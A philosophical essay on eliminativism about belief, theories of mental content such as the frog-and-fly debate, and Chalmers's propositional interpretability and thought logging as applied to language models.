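Churchland called folk psychology a stagnant or degenerating research programme, a term he took from the Hungarian philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos thought we should judge a research programme, meaning a series of related theories, over time rather than a single theory at one moment. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Such adjustments can be good science. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had placed it.

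Lakatos counted a change to a theory as progressive if the new version made predictions that the old one did not, and at least some of them proved correct. A research programme degenerates if its supporters only patch it to accommodate past failures. Lakatos also compared programmes with their rivals, and he allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme, particularly while they had nothing better.

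The hard core of folk psychology is roughly that people do what they believe will get them what they want. Its protective belt includes the usual explanations for why someone didn't. Suppose a tourist believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, wants to see the paintings, and still turns up on a Monday. We say that she lost track of the days. That explanation can be tested, since she should then miss her other Monday appointments too, but it adds no new general law. If Churchland's history is right, folk psychology has added none for centuries. If so, it fails the first condition and has no new predictions to which the second could apply.

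This describes the everyday practice fairly, but it is an odd criticism, because most people use folk psychology to get along with their families and colleagues, not to discover anything. The test is better suited to the sciences that have adopted the concept of belief, and they do better on it. For example, Kurdi and Dunham's experiment on implicit attitudes confirmed a prediction that the rival theory of mere associations did not make. Jenson, however, argues from experiments that the concept of belief should be dropped because different ways of measuring belief give conflicting results.

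Comparison with rival theories also favours keeping belief for now. In Fodor's example, a caller from Arizona could predict which airport Fodor would walk through and when. Nobody can yet make a prediction like that from a description of someone's brain.

### How much the failures show

Defenders of folk psychology say that it was never meant to explain sleep. Economists don't reject the theory of supply and demand for failing to explain earthquakes. The same reply applies to catching a ball and seeing in three dimensions, which people don't ordinarily explain by beliefs.

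The reply is weaker for memory, learning and mental illness, because people offer everyday explanations of these. We say that a man missed a meeting because he forgot it, but we can't say much about how forgetting works. However, this shows that folk psychology is incomplete, not that it is false. Churchland accepted this distinction, saying that the failures show the theory to be superficial but don't yet show it to be false. He also said that its success might come partly from our applying it selectively.

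Churchland's claim that folk psychology has stagnated is also too strong. Many people now explain behaviour by unconscious desires, which was much less common before Freud. A theory may also stay the same because it is good enough for its purpose. Churchland replied that only a perfect theory has no need to develop, and that folk psychology is far from perfect. Its flaws are a good reason to look for a better theory, but an old and imperfect theory can still be roughly true.

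### The alchemist's defence

Fodor would not worry about the lack of fit with neuroscience. If belief is a functional state, psychologists can have laws about it that nobody could restate in physical terms, just as economists have Gresham's law.

Churchland answered with an imaginary defence of alchemy. Alchemists explained the properties of substances by four spirits, one of which, called mercury, made metals shine and melt. Chemists abandoned these spirits when they developed a better theory of matter. Suppose an alchemist had said that "being ensouled by mercury" is a functional state, and that a thing is in that state if it tends to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other things in certain ways, whatever it consists of. This trick, which could also save phlogiston, would make the details of atoms irrelevant and let alchemy describe a level of organisation that chemistry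 could never replace.

The comparison with alchemy shows that redefining a posit by its functional role isn't enough to make it respectable, but it doesn't show that beliefs are like the alchemists' spirits. That depends on whether the functional description of belief picks out states that support successful explanations, and defenders of belief claim that it does. Churchland conceded that his criticism was not entirely fair to Fodor, who thought the best functional description of the mind had to be discovered through research.

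Other critics say that folk psychology describes how people ought to reason, so evidence about how they do reason cannot refute it. Churchland pointed out that a law can depend on logical relations without prescribing anything, just as the gas law depends on arithmetical relations without prescribing how gases ought to behave. He thought folk psychology seems to set a standard only because we value most of the patterns it describes. We don't value all of them. For example, people are usually shattered when they learn that they can't have something they want with all their heart.

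### Folk psychology as a model

Churchland's argument fails at its first step if folk psychology is not a theory. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, suggests it is more like a scientific model. On his account, a theory makes claims about the world, whereas a model is an imaginary structure that scientists compare with the world. Biologists, for example, use simplified populations with made-up genotypes and fitness values to understand evolution. Two biologists can use the same model of the same animals and disagree about how it represents them. One may think it correctly describes the causes of change, while the other uses it only to predict results. Godfrey-Smith calls these different construals of the model.

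People similarly build a rough model of someone's beliefs, hopes and fears and use it to work out what the person would do. How literally they take the model depends on the situation. A driver who wonders whether the car ahead wants to turn left needs only a prediction, while a court that asks whether a man feared for his life when he fired a shot wants to know what was really going on inside him. People also apply the model to dogs and governments, usually less literally. According to Godfrey-Smith, folk psychology itself is committed to nothing, so it can't be false.

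He expects cognitive scientists to keep some parts of the model and drop others. They might keep the distinction between states that represent how things are and states that represent what the creature wants, but drop the idea that the first kind have propositions as contents. Whether they still called those states beliefs would depend partly on whether they wanted to stress the similarity to the old model.

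But an eliminativist can aim the same arguments at a particular construal. If a court takes talk of fear and belief as a literal account of inner causes, that account can be false. Godfrey-Smith also accepts a drawback of his view, which is that many everyday statements about what people believe will have no definite truth conditions. If Marta says that her friend believes the café is open, and has no particular construal in mind, there may be no fact about whether she is right.

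One can also hold that folk psychology makes claims, but only modest ones. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* defends a reading on which folk psychology would survive Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument that neural networks that store no separate beliefs threaten the whole idea of belief.

### Does eliminativism refute itself?

Some critics think eliminativism contradicts itself. They say that a sentence is only a string of noises unless the speaker uses it to express a belief and intends to communicate. On this view, if there are no beliefs or intentions, the statement that there are none is meaningless and so can't be true.

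Paul Churchland replied that the critics assume a theory of meaning that depends on folk psychology, and that an eliminativist will reject that theory too. He borrowed a comparison from Patricia Churchland, in which someone in the seventeenth century denies that living things contain a vital spirit. A critic answers that if this were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, would therefore be dead, and could not be saying anything meaningful. The critic's answer assumes that life requires a vital spirit, which is the claim in dispute.

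The comparison is a good answer to the charge of contradiction. But biologists eventually explained how living things work without appealing to a vital spirit, whereas eliminativists have not yet explained what it is to assert something, or to have a reason for it, without mentioning beliefs. Churchland thought that a mature neuroscience would supply new standards for good thinking. Until it does, his view is incomplete, though not inconsistent.

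### Stich's case against belief

Stich argued against belief on different grounds in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). His main complaint was that the everyday concept is too vague and too dependent on the observer for science to use.

On Stich's account, when we say that someone believes that P, we mean roughly that they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say "P" sincerely. The two states may be similar in their causes and effects, in the other beliefs that accompany them, or in what they refer to. The context determines which of these similarities matter and how similar the states must be.

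His best-known case is an elderly woman he called Mrs T. As a young woman she had been shocked by the assassination of President McKinley, and she often talked about it. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Near the end of her life, she still answered that McKinley had been assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination was. Most people hesitate to say that she still believed McKinley was assassinated, although it is hard to say when she stopped believing it. A relative who wants to know whether she remembers anything at all might say that she believed it, while a historian looking for a witness would say that she didn't.

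Stich concluded that laws about belief would work best for people who resemble the psychologist. These laws would apply less clearly to small children, people with severe mental illness, and members of societies with very different ideas.

Reference causes a different problem. Two tourists in different cities might read identical notices saying "The museum is closed on Mondays". Their beliefs are about different museums, so one may be true and the other false. Yet the same things may be going on in their heads, and both will come back on Tuesday. Stich thought psychologists should treat them alike. He defended a principle of autonomy, according to which psychology should concern only what depends on a person's current internal physical state. If someone replaced him with an exact physical copy, the copy would move and speak just as he would have. It could sign the papers to sell his car,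 but it would not sell the car, because it doesn't own it. Stich thought explaining this difference was not a job for psychology.

He distinguished three views of what a science of the mind should say.

- On the strong representational theory, thinking involves inner sentences, and the laws of psychology sort mental states by their content. They are laws about what people do if they believe that P.
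- On the weak representational theory, the laws mention only the syntax of the inner sentences, but those sentences still have content, and psychologists should say what it is.
- On the syntactic theory, which Stich preferred, the laws mention only syntax and psychologists need not assign any content.

Fodor had already said that mental processes respond to the syntax of inner sentences, not their meaning. Stich asked why the laws of psychology should then mention meaning.

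Mrs T's case shows the difference. Someone might tell her that if McKinley was assassinated, he is buried in Ohio, and she might reply that he must be buried in Ohio. A psychologist could try to explain her reply by the law that people who believe that P, and that if P then Q, tend to believe that Q. But the law applies only if she believes that McKinley was assassinated, and there is no clear answer to whether she does. The syntactic theory can explain her reply without settling what she believes. On this theory, she already has an inner sentence ASSASSINATED (MCKINLEY), and she gains another with the form IF A, THEN B, where A is that same sentence. A rule that matches the two produces the conclusion. The theory can also explain why she can't work out that McKinley is dead, since her mind no longer contains the sentences that once connected ASSASSINATED with DEAD.

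### Replies to Stich

Critics of the syntactic theory say it misses patterns that psychologists can describe in terms of content. For example, people who think a building is on fire usually leave it. They may have smelled smoke, heard an alarm or read a note in French, but they all represent the building as being on fire. If different syntactic states can represent this, a psychologist who refuses to mention content can't say what these people have in common.

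Aydede (1996), in *Syntax, content and functionalism*, argues that Stich's syntactic theory has the same vagueness and dependence on the observer that Stich found in content-based psychology. Suppose we say that Mrs T and her doctor both have the symbol ASSASSINATED. Their brains may encode it differently, so we can't compare its physical shape. We have to compare its role in each of them, and it does much less in her than in him. We must then decide how similar the roles have to be, which was also the difficulty with belief.

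Fodor tried to keep content by proposing that psychology use only narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on what is inside the head. The two tourists' beliefs would have the same narrow content, even though they are about different museums. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, Stich replied that narrow content sorts mental states too coarsely for a serious science, and compared it with "fat syntax", which sorts them more finely by their causal connections, including those to perception and action. Fat syntax may help with the tourists, but it makes Aydede's objection harder to avoid, since hardly any two people have states with exactly the same connections.

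Stich's criticisms therefore count more against belief as a precise scientific category than in favour of his replacement. Our everyday concept of belief doesn't settle cases like Mrs T's. Scientists could respond by giving up the concept, or by describing which parts of a belief's usual role she has kept and which she has lost.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if Churchland and Stich are right that folk psychology is badly wrong, concluding that people have no beliefs is a further step. Stich takes that step in Horgan and Woodward's version of his argument. He argues that if a mature psychology has no states that match those of folk psychology, then folk psychology is radically false and people do not have beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares this reasoning to the way people stopped believing in witches, phlogiston and caloric, a fluid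 that scientists once thought was heat.

Stich and Ravenscroft find this reasoning unclear. They distinguish three claims: that folk psychology is seriously mistaken, that a mature science will not refer to beliefs, and that there are no beliefs. Eliminativists sometimes seem to infer the third directly from the first, and sometimes by way of the second, but they seldom give an argument. The step from the second to the third is doubtful. Botanists have no use for a scientific category of weeds, since a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want, but weeds still exist.

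The first route fails as a general rule, because scientists often keep a posit after rejecting much of what they had said about it. John Dalton thought that atoms were indivisible. When physicists learned to split them, they rejected Dalton's claim but still held that atoms exist. Whether belief is more like the atom or phlogiston depends partly on how words like "belief" refer to things.

According to one theory of reference, a theoretical term refers to whatever fits most of what the theory says about it, or to nothing if nothing comes close. Stich (1986) relied on something like this in *Leaving belief behind*. He said that "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from its place in a commonsense theory (folk psychology), so scientists who use the word very differently are not talking about beliefs. Churchland likewise thought that the meaning of a theoretical term depends on the laws in which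 it appears. If this is right and folk psychology is radically false, we can reasonably conclude that there are no beliefs.

Other philosophers think that a word can refer to something because it is causally connected to it, even if speakers have badly mistaken ideas about it. People used the word "gold" for gold long before anyone knew that it was an element. The philosopher William Lycan applied this to belief. He was willing to give up much of the common-sense view of beliefs and still hold that we had been talking about them all along. On his view, "belief" refers to a natural kind that we only partly understand, and psychologists will find out what it is.

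A theory of this sort can make it too easy to count a posit as real. Something caused early chemists to talk about phlogiston, too, but it would be strange to conclude that phlogiston was real and turned out to be the exchange of oxygen. Lycan's argument works only if some kind of state plays enough of the role of belief, which remains an open question.

In 1996, Stich accepted that his earlier argument had assumed the first theory of reference, and that its conclusion did not follow on Lycan's theory. He then tried to work out which theory was correct, but decided that the answer would not settle whether beliefs exist. He thought that whether scientists had said that an old posit did not exist or that people had been wrong about it may have depended on their personalities and the politics of the time. If so, there may be no fact yet about whether eliminativism is true, however much we learn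 about the brain.

Stich and Ravenscroft also point out that "folk psychology" can refer to a theory stored in people's heads or to one implicit in how they talk. If people predict one another by simulation and have no stored theory, then no theory of the first kind exists to be false. An eliminativist would then have to show that everyday talk contains a theory and that it is badly mistaken.

### What might replace belief

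Churchland described three possible replacements and admitted that all lacked detail. In the first, neuroscientists describe a person's cognitive state as a figurative solid in a space of four or five dimensions, and discover laws about how these solids move and interact. A sentence that the person would agree to is like a shadow of the solid. It carries some information, which is why people can communicate by talking, but it leaves out most of what matters.

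In the second, people discover that their brains can learn a much more powerful language, whose expressions are not true or false. Once everyone has learned it, they no longer use sentences that could express beliefs, so they stop describing one another as having them. In the third, engineers connect separate brains in a way similar to how the two halves of one brain are connected, and people might then understand one another without using propositions. The two halves exchange information through about 200 million fibres, which Churchland estimated could carry at least 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English.

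The first proposal is the closest to how scientists now describe neural networks. Churchland (1992) set the two vocabularies against each other in the title of a later paper, *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes*. An activation vector is a list of numbers giving the activity level of each unit in part of a network. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. As the network processes an input, its weights determine how its state moves through this space.

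### What replacement implies for machines

If there are no beliefs, then neither Marta nor her assistant has any. Eliminativism therefore gives no support to people who say that humans really believe things while machines only appear to, because eliminativists deny that humans believe things. Someone who dismisses talk of a language model's beliefs as a misleading way to describe numbers and connections needs to explain why talk of a person's beliefs is not an equally misleading way to describe a brain, and they cannot get that explanation from eliminativism.

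The replacement view does allow other differences between people and machines. Churchland thought artificial intelligence was possible, but he compared some attempts at it to those of alchemists, who could make metal that looked and behaved somewhat like gold but wasn't gold. He warned that copying the outward signs of intelligence might also fail to produce intelligence, and that scientists might first have to discover the kind of process underlying those signs. A mature neuroscience might find such a process in people but not in a language model, or in both, and either way scientists would be comparing them by something other than belief.

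Stich's syntactic theory also applies to people and machines alike, since its laws do not depend on what inner symbols mean. If a machine's inner sentences interacted by the same rules as a person's, the same psychology would cover both.

In the museum case, an eliminativist would say that the assistant neither believed the museum was closed on Mondays when it planned Marta's trip nor believed it was open when it answered Joel. Different activations produced the two answers. To explain the warning about the café, a researcher would trace how the earlier text and the activations it produced made that warning likely. The two answers still contradict each other as English sentences, but on this view the assistant has no conflicting beliefs to reconcile.

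The assistant would also not have lied in the usual sense, since lying depends on what the speaker believes. Developers could still check whether the states that guided the plan for Marta were also active when the assistant gave Joel the wrong hours, and change its training if they were. But they would need a new explanation of why such a case is worse than an ordinary error.

For now, this vocabulary is much harder to use than the one it is meant to replace. If Marta supposes that the assistant thinks the museum is closed on Mondays, she can predict the warning about the café, but she couldn't predict it from a complete list of the assistant's activations without much more analysis. The case for replacement will be much stronger if researchers learn to predict such behaviour better from activations without describing what the activations represent. If they can do so only by saying that certain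 activations represent the museum as closed, they will have kept at least the idea of content.

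## Neutrality: a theory of content without a verdict on belief

Researchers can keep the idea of content without deciding what to do about belief. If certain activations in Marta's assistant represent the museum as closed on Mondays, that helps explain why it planned her visit for Tuesday, whether or not the assistant believes anything. To work out what the activations represent, researchers need a theory of what gives inner states their content. Philosophers call such a theory a psychosemantics, by analogy with linguistic semantics, the study of what words and sentences mean.

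### Dividing the problem

The American philosopher Hartry Field separated the question of content from the question of belief in his paper "Mental Representation" (1978). Crane (1990), in *The Language of Thought*, cites it, along with Fodor's work, for the inner-sentence view of belief. Field's proposal has the following form:

A person believes that p if and only if they stand in relation R to an inner sentence S that means that p.

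Philosophers describe R as having a sentence in one's belief box, and Field expected a functional account of R that does not mention what the sentence means. To explain meaning, he used the logician Alfred Tarski's method of defining truth. We first say what the simplest parts of a sentence refer to, and then work out when the whole sentence is true. If MUSEUM refers to a certain museum and CLOSED-MONDAYS applies to whatever closes on Mondays, the sentence that joins them is true if that museum closes on Mondays. We still have to explain in physical terms why MUSEUM refers to the museum.

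One theory of meaning can apply to every attitude. The tourist, the guard and the manager in the earlier example stand in different relations to inner sentences with the same content, so an explanation of that content covers all three.

A neutral theorist works on meaning and leaves R open. They can also drop Field's assumption that the inner states are sentences, and ask what a map or a pattern of activity represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers who think belief requires an inner representation can disagree about what else it requires.

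### The frog and the pellet

A frog catches flies by snapping at small dark things that move across its field of view. It will also snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The same kind of state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap in both cases, and philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents. The example suits a neutral theorist because they can debate this without first deciding whether frogs have beliefs.

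If the signal represents a fly, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. Any theory of content has to allow for mistakes, because a state that could never be false would not represent the world as being one way rather than another. Chalmers treats allowing for mistakes as a test a theory must pass, not as one of the factors that determine what a state represents.

The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, cannot explain error. Flies and pellets both cause the frog's snap signal, so on this theory the signal represents something that is either a fly or a pellet, and the frog is right every time. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and much of the later work on content tries to solve it.

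### Information

On informational theories, a state represents what it carries information about. Dretske gave an exact definition in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and the background conditions, but less than 1 given the background conditions alone.

Suppose that flies cause 98 of every 100 snap signals in a pond and pellets cause the other two. The probability of a fly, given the signal, is 0.98, which is less than 1, so the signal does not carry the information that there is a fly. The probability of a fly or a pellet is 1, so the signal does carry that information, and the disjunction problem returns. If we lowered the standard to 0.95, the signal would carry information about flies and be wrong 2 per cent of the time. But it would also carry information about insects,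 about small dark things and about things that are either flies or pellets, and most of these correlate with it at least as well as flies do.

Dretske's first solution was to distinguish a learning period from later use. During learning, a teacher or the environment ensures that the state occurs only when something is F. This fixes the state's content, so if anything else triggers the state later, that is an error. Fodor objected that learning has no sharp end. He also pointed out that a pellet passing during the learning period would have triggered the state too, so the state was never a sign of flies alone.

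Chalmers describes a looser requirement, on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, perhaps those of the environment in which the organism evolved. On this view, a neuron in the visual system represents edges at a certain angle because its firing correlated with such edges in that environment. The neuron can therefore misrepresent in other environments, but a theorist still has to say which conditions are relevant and why.

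### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to distinguish errors from correct uses without mentioning learning or evolution. Suppose someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". On Fodor's account, this counts as an error since cows can cause that thought only because horses do, and not the other way round. If horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too. But if cows stopped causing it, perhaps because the person had bought a better torch, horses would still cause it.

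Roughly, Fodor's condition is that a symbol means X if it is a law that Xs cause the symbol, and if anything else that causes it does so only because Xs do. When someone mistakes a cow for a horse and thinks "horse", the thought is an error because cows cause that symbol only because horses do, and horses could still cause it if cows didn't.

The frog is a difficult case for this theory. Its eyes cannot distinguish a fly from a pellet, so any change to the frog that stopped one from causing the signal would probably stop the other. Both links seem to depend on a more basic one between the signal and small dark moving things. Fodor was willing to accept that the signal represents such things, in which case the frog is right about the pellet, although it gains nothing by catching it. The frog would be wrong only if something else set off the signal, such as an experimenter's electrode.

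The best-known objection is that the theory leaves the dependence unexplained. The natural explanation, that cows cause the thought "horse" only because the person has mistaken them for horses, assumes that the thought already means horse, and Fodor wanted to explain meaning without assuming it. He replied that his condition requires only that the dependence exist, whatever the reason for it. Critics answer that without a reason we can't tell whether the dependence holds in the right cases.

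### Biological and learned function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only pumping is its function, because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping. A diseased heart still has this function even though it pumps badly. Ruth Millikan used this idea in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) to explain how a representation can be false.

On Millikan's theory, a state represents what had to be true for the mechanisms that use it to do the work for which natural selection preserved them. The snap signal leads the frog to snap and swallow. This helped the frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so the signal represents food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Mistakes can even outnumber successes. Beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger, and the slap means danger even if most alarms are false, because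 fleeing helped earlier beavers only when the danger was real.

Karen Neander accepted that content depends on function but looked at how the frog produces the signal. The frog's visual system has the function of responding to certain features, and the ones that affect it are being small, dark and in motion. Being nutritious has no effect on the frog's eyes. She concluded that the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore represented it correctly. If a frog with a damaged visual system produced the signal at the sight of something large and pale, that would be an error.

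The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined the case that people most often cite against theories of function. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to greet his friends. It has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on these theories its states have no functions and represent nothing, although it would act just as Davidson would. Millikan accepted this consequence because she thought a theory of representation should explain how real animals work and need not agree with our intuitions about impossible creatures.

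A neural network has a training history, though it has no ancestors in the ordinary sense. Dretske held in his later work that learning can give a state the function of indicating something, if the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Training might similarly give a function to a state in a language model. A copy of the model's weights would differ from Davidson's double, since developers make the copy because of what the original learned to do.

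### Use in inference

According to inferentialists, a state's content comes from how it interacts with other states. Suppose a thinker has a symbol that joins two sentences. The thinker infers the joined sentence from the separate sentences A and B, and infers both A and B from the joined sentence. The symbol then means "and", whatever it looks like and whatever caused it. This meaning would be hard to explain by information, since nothing in the world correlates with "and".

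The frog draws few inferences, if any, so a use theorist has to look at its actions. Chalmers's rough principle is that a system desires something if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. We can reverse this principle to work out the content of the frog's belief-like state from its goal. If the goal is to eat, a snap will achieve it only if there is food in front of the frog. The signal therefore represents food, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. In people, inferences allow for error in a similar way. Someone who takes a pellet for a fly will wrongly infer that it can crawl.

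The usual difficulty for inferentialism is that people draw different inferences. Two tourists may both think the museum is closed on Mondays. One concludes that its café is closed too, while the other, who knows the café has its own entrance, does not. If every inference contributes to content, their thoughts have different contents, and hardly any two people think the same thing. If only some inferences contribute, we need to know which. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that merely reflect what someone knows about the world.

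### Exploited correspondence

Nicholas Shea combined parts of these theories in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He begins with a task that a system performs reliably and came to perform because of the results, through natural selection, learning or its own survival. A state's content is the relation to the world that explains how the system succeeds at the task. That relation may be a correlation, as with the snap signal, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among inner states match relations among things outside and the system uses the match.

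For example, a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, contains cells that each become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. When the rat pauses, the cells can become active in a sequence that traces a route, which the rat may then take. The connections among the cells correspond to paths through the room, which helps explain how the rat reaches its goal. If someone has blocked one of the paths, the cells may still trace it, in which case the rat has misrepresented the room.

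The frog has a simpler map. Objects in neighbouring directions activate neighbouring spots in the optic tectum, a part of the frog's brain, and each spot leads to a snap in the matching direction. In the 1940s, the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. When a fly appeared above them, their brains represented it as below and they snapped downwards. They never learned to correct this.

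Under Shea's condition, however, the map's arrangement must match the frog's surroundings and the frog must exploit that arrangement. If each spot just triggers its own movement, the correlation between spots and directions explains every snap, and the arrangement contributes nothing. The frog would exploit the arrangement if, for example, it aimed ahead of a moving fly by finding the next spot along.

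Shea adds this requirement because, with enough freedom in how we match things up, we can make any collection of states correspond to any other of the same size. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to Bertrand Russell in 1928. Shea excludes most of the unwanted matches by counting only relations among states that affect the system's processing. Even so, more than one relation to the world may explain the frog's success about equally well, and the content of its signal may then be no more exact than "there is something to eat over there."

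Chalmers thinks that information accounts well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Accounts based on use handle such concepts better but leave much undetermined. Philosophers therefore increasingly appeal to both information and use. None of them has a complete theory, and they still give different answers about the frog.

### Thought logging

Chalmers applies these ideas to AI in the 2025 paper introduced earlier. His programme, propositional interpretability, aims to explain what an AI system does in terms of its attitudes to contents. He expects researchers to revise the everyday categories of belief and desire as the work proceeds, so he defines the programme in terms of generalised propositional attitudes.

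These are more general than ordinary attitudes in two respects. The attitude need not be one we have a word for. It can be a model, a goal, a probability or something researchers have yet to describe. The content also need not be structured like a sentence. A mouse may have a map-like representation of places, and Chalmers counts the mouse as endorsing a spatial structure. This account can therefore handle the hiker who finds an oasis with a mental map, a case that was a problem for Fodor's reduction.

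His central proposal is thought logging. A thought logger would take a description of an AI system's computations, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list the system's attitudes as they change. Chalmers gives a very simple log for a chess program, with four entries:

1. It has the goal of winning the game.
2. It judges, with a credence of 0.8, that it will win if it moves its queen to f8.
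3. It has the goal of moving its queen to f8.
4. It moves its queen to f8.

A complete log may be impossible because, as with the number of planets, having one belief can mean having endlessly many others. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at a given time, or those that match a query. He would also like a log to show a system's reasons by linking earlier attitudes to the later ones they support. The chess log would then link the goal of winning and the judgement about the queen to the new goal of moving it. A log could also be extended to record the mechanism responsible for each attitude.

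The idea comes from a puzzle the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. He asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew all the physical facts about him. The exercise is hypothetical for a person, because nobody knows all those facts, but developers can record nearly everything relevant about a neural network, including its weights, activations, inputs and outputs. Chalmers argues that if we also had a complete psychosemantics, we could use it with these records to derive the network's attitudes.

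Some contents also depend on the environment, as Stich's example of two tourists with identical notices showed. Chalmers proposes giving the thought logger facts about the environment when they are available. Otherwise, the logger could use a description that stays close to the information the system has, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water", or "the museum Marta asked about" instead of the museum's name.

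### Why the programme avoids the dispute about minds

People usually think of beliefs as mental states, which would mean that a machine without a mind has no beliefs. Whether machines have minds is very controversial. The claims that a chess program has a goal and that a robot has a model of a room are less controversial. Chalmers gives the very simple example of a thermostat, which plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. Someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness, understanding or free will can accept all this, because these are generalised attitudes, which require none of them.

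Chalmers does not think this settles whether machines have real beliefs. He describes a separate project that would use the same methods to find out whether AI systems have genuine mental states. But he suspects that the word "belief" covers several related notions, so that disputes about which of them is really belief will be partly verbal. This resembles Dretske's position on animals.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers later described the systems that people converse with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can use a suitable method to interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as explaining that interpretivists, who hold that the right kind of behaviour is enough for belief, define belief itself in exactly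 this way. Chalmers uses their definition only to introduce the term "quasi-belief".

Quasi-beliefs make it easier to talk about language models, but they are not quite what the thought logger was meant to find. A log of generalised attitudes depends on what a system's inner states represent, whereas a quasi-belief depends on behaviour, so a system could have one even if no single inner state had the matching content. Reporting that Marta's assistant quasi-believes the museum is closed on Mondays avoids the dispute about minds, but does not describe the assistant's activations.

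### Believed, wanted or supposed

A theory of content leaves open whether a system believes, wants or supposes what it represents, because on Field's division the same sentence can be the object of any attitude. But Chalmers's chess log contains both goals and judgements, and it would be useless if it didn't distinguish them. So the neutral theorist has to explain at least part of R.

They can reply that we can sort states by what they do without calling any of them beliefs. In the thermostat, the state that represents the current temperature changes when the room warms up. The setting stays the same, and the heater runs until the two match. The current reading functions as a model and the setting as a goal. This distinction is a small part of a theory of R, and drawing it doesn't require deciding whether thermostats believe anything.

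Belief and acceptance are harder to tell apart. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise the possibility that language models accept things without believing them. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, even if one does not believe it. A cautious traveller with an old guidebook might accept that a museum is closed on Mondays and plan accordingly. Her plan would look the same if she believed it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what people accept changes with what is at stake. If the traveller were passing the museum on a Monday anyway, she might check whether it was open.

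Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are precise enough to detect this difference. They suggest that researchers vary the evidence and the stakes in many settings and observe how the model's behaviour changes. A neutral theorist can do this and record the results without using either word. The results would show that a state guides planning, changes when the model reads the museum's website and does not change when a wasted trip would have worse consequences. That is most of what we would want to know before calling the state a belief, so refusing to use the word would make little practical difference.

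### More than one correct log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises an older problem from Quine and Davidson, who argued that incompatible interpretations of a person can fit all the evidence equally well. If this is also true of AI systems, there may be no unique series of attitudes for a thought logger to recover, and the logger's output will depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

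Chalmers's chess program illustrates the difficulty. We could log it as wanting to win and judging that the queen move will probably win, or as wanting to lose and judging that the move will probably lose. Both logs fit the same move. Observing more games will not show which log is correct if the second reverses every goal and every judgement about winning in the first.

The reversed log is easy to reject on other grounds. It makes the program wrong about nearly every position it plays, and Davidson held that we should avoid interpretations that attribute massive error. We can also examine the program's internal states. If the state that supposedly represents losing occurs mainly in positions that lead to wins, an informational theory gives us a reason to say it represents winning. The problem is most serious for interpreters who consider only behaviour and assumptions about rationality,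 and *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* concludes that we must either abandon that approach or justify stricter constraints. Lewis allowed his interpreter to use all the physical facts about Karl, and Chalmers allows his to use all the computational facts.

But inner facts don't remove the problem entirely. We could know every detail of a frog's nervous system and still disagree about whether the snap signal represents food or a small dark thing. Friedman and Duede mention that researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello got very different results when they described the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that people's background assumptions about representation determine which evidence they count as relevant. So a follower of Millikan and a follower of Neander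 could write different logs for the same frog.

Davidson was not troubled by this. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. The comparison is reassuring when two logs support the same predictions and differ only in how they describe the contents, as they might for the frog in its pond. It is not reassuring if one log listed a harmless goal for an AI system, another listed a dangerous one, and nothing about the system favoured either. A researcher can reasonably rely on a thought log after checking that the alternatives agree on the point that matters.

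### Thermostats and vacuum cleaners

If a thermostat has generalised attitudes, saying that a language model has them may not mean much. Chalmers himself calls quasi-beliefs "cheap". His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, which we can interpret as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover it. Congdon adds ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions. We could say that ELIZA quasi-desired to know more about its users. Congdon thinks that a language model differs from ELIZA in kind, and that a term covering both doesn't capture the difference.

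A neutral theorist can reply that the notion sets only a minimum. "Has a mass" applies to both feathers and planets, and physicists learn something only when they measure how much. Similarly, a thermostat represents a single quantity and can do one thing about it, while Marta's assistant combined content about the museum's hours with content about cafés and used the result to give advice. A thought log would show how many contents a system can represent, whether it can recombine them and how widely it uses them. These differences would separate the assistant from a thermostat even if both represent things.

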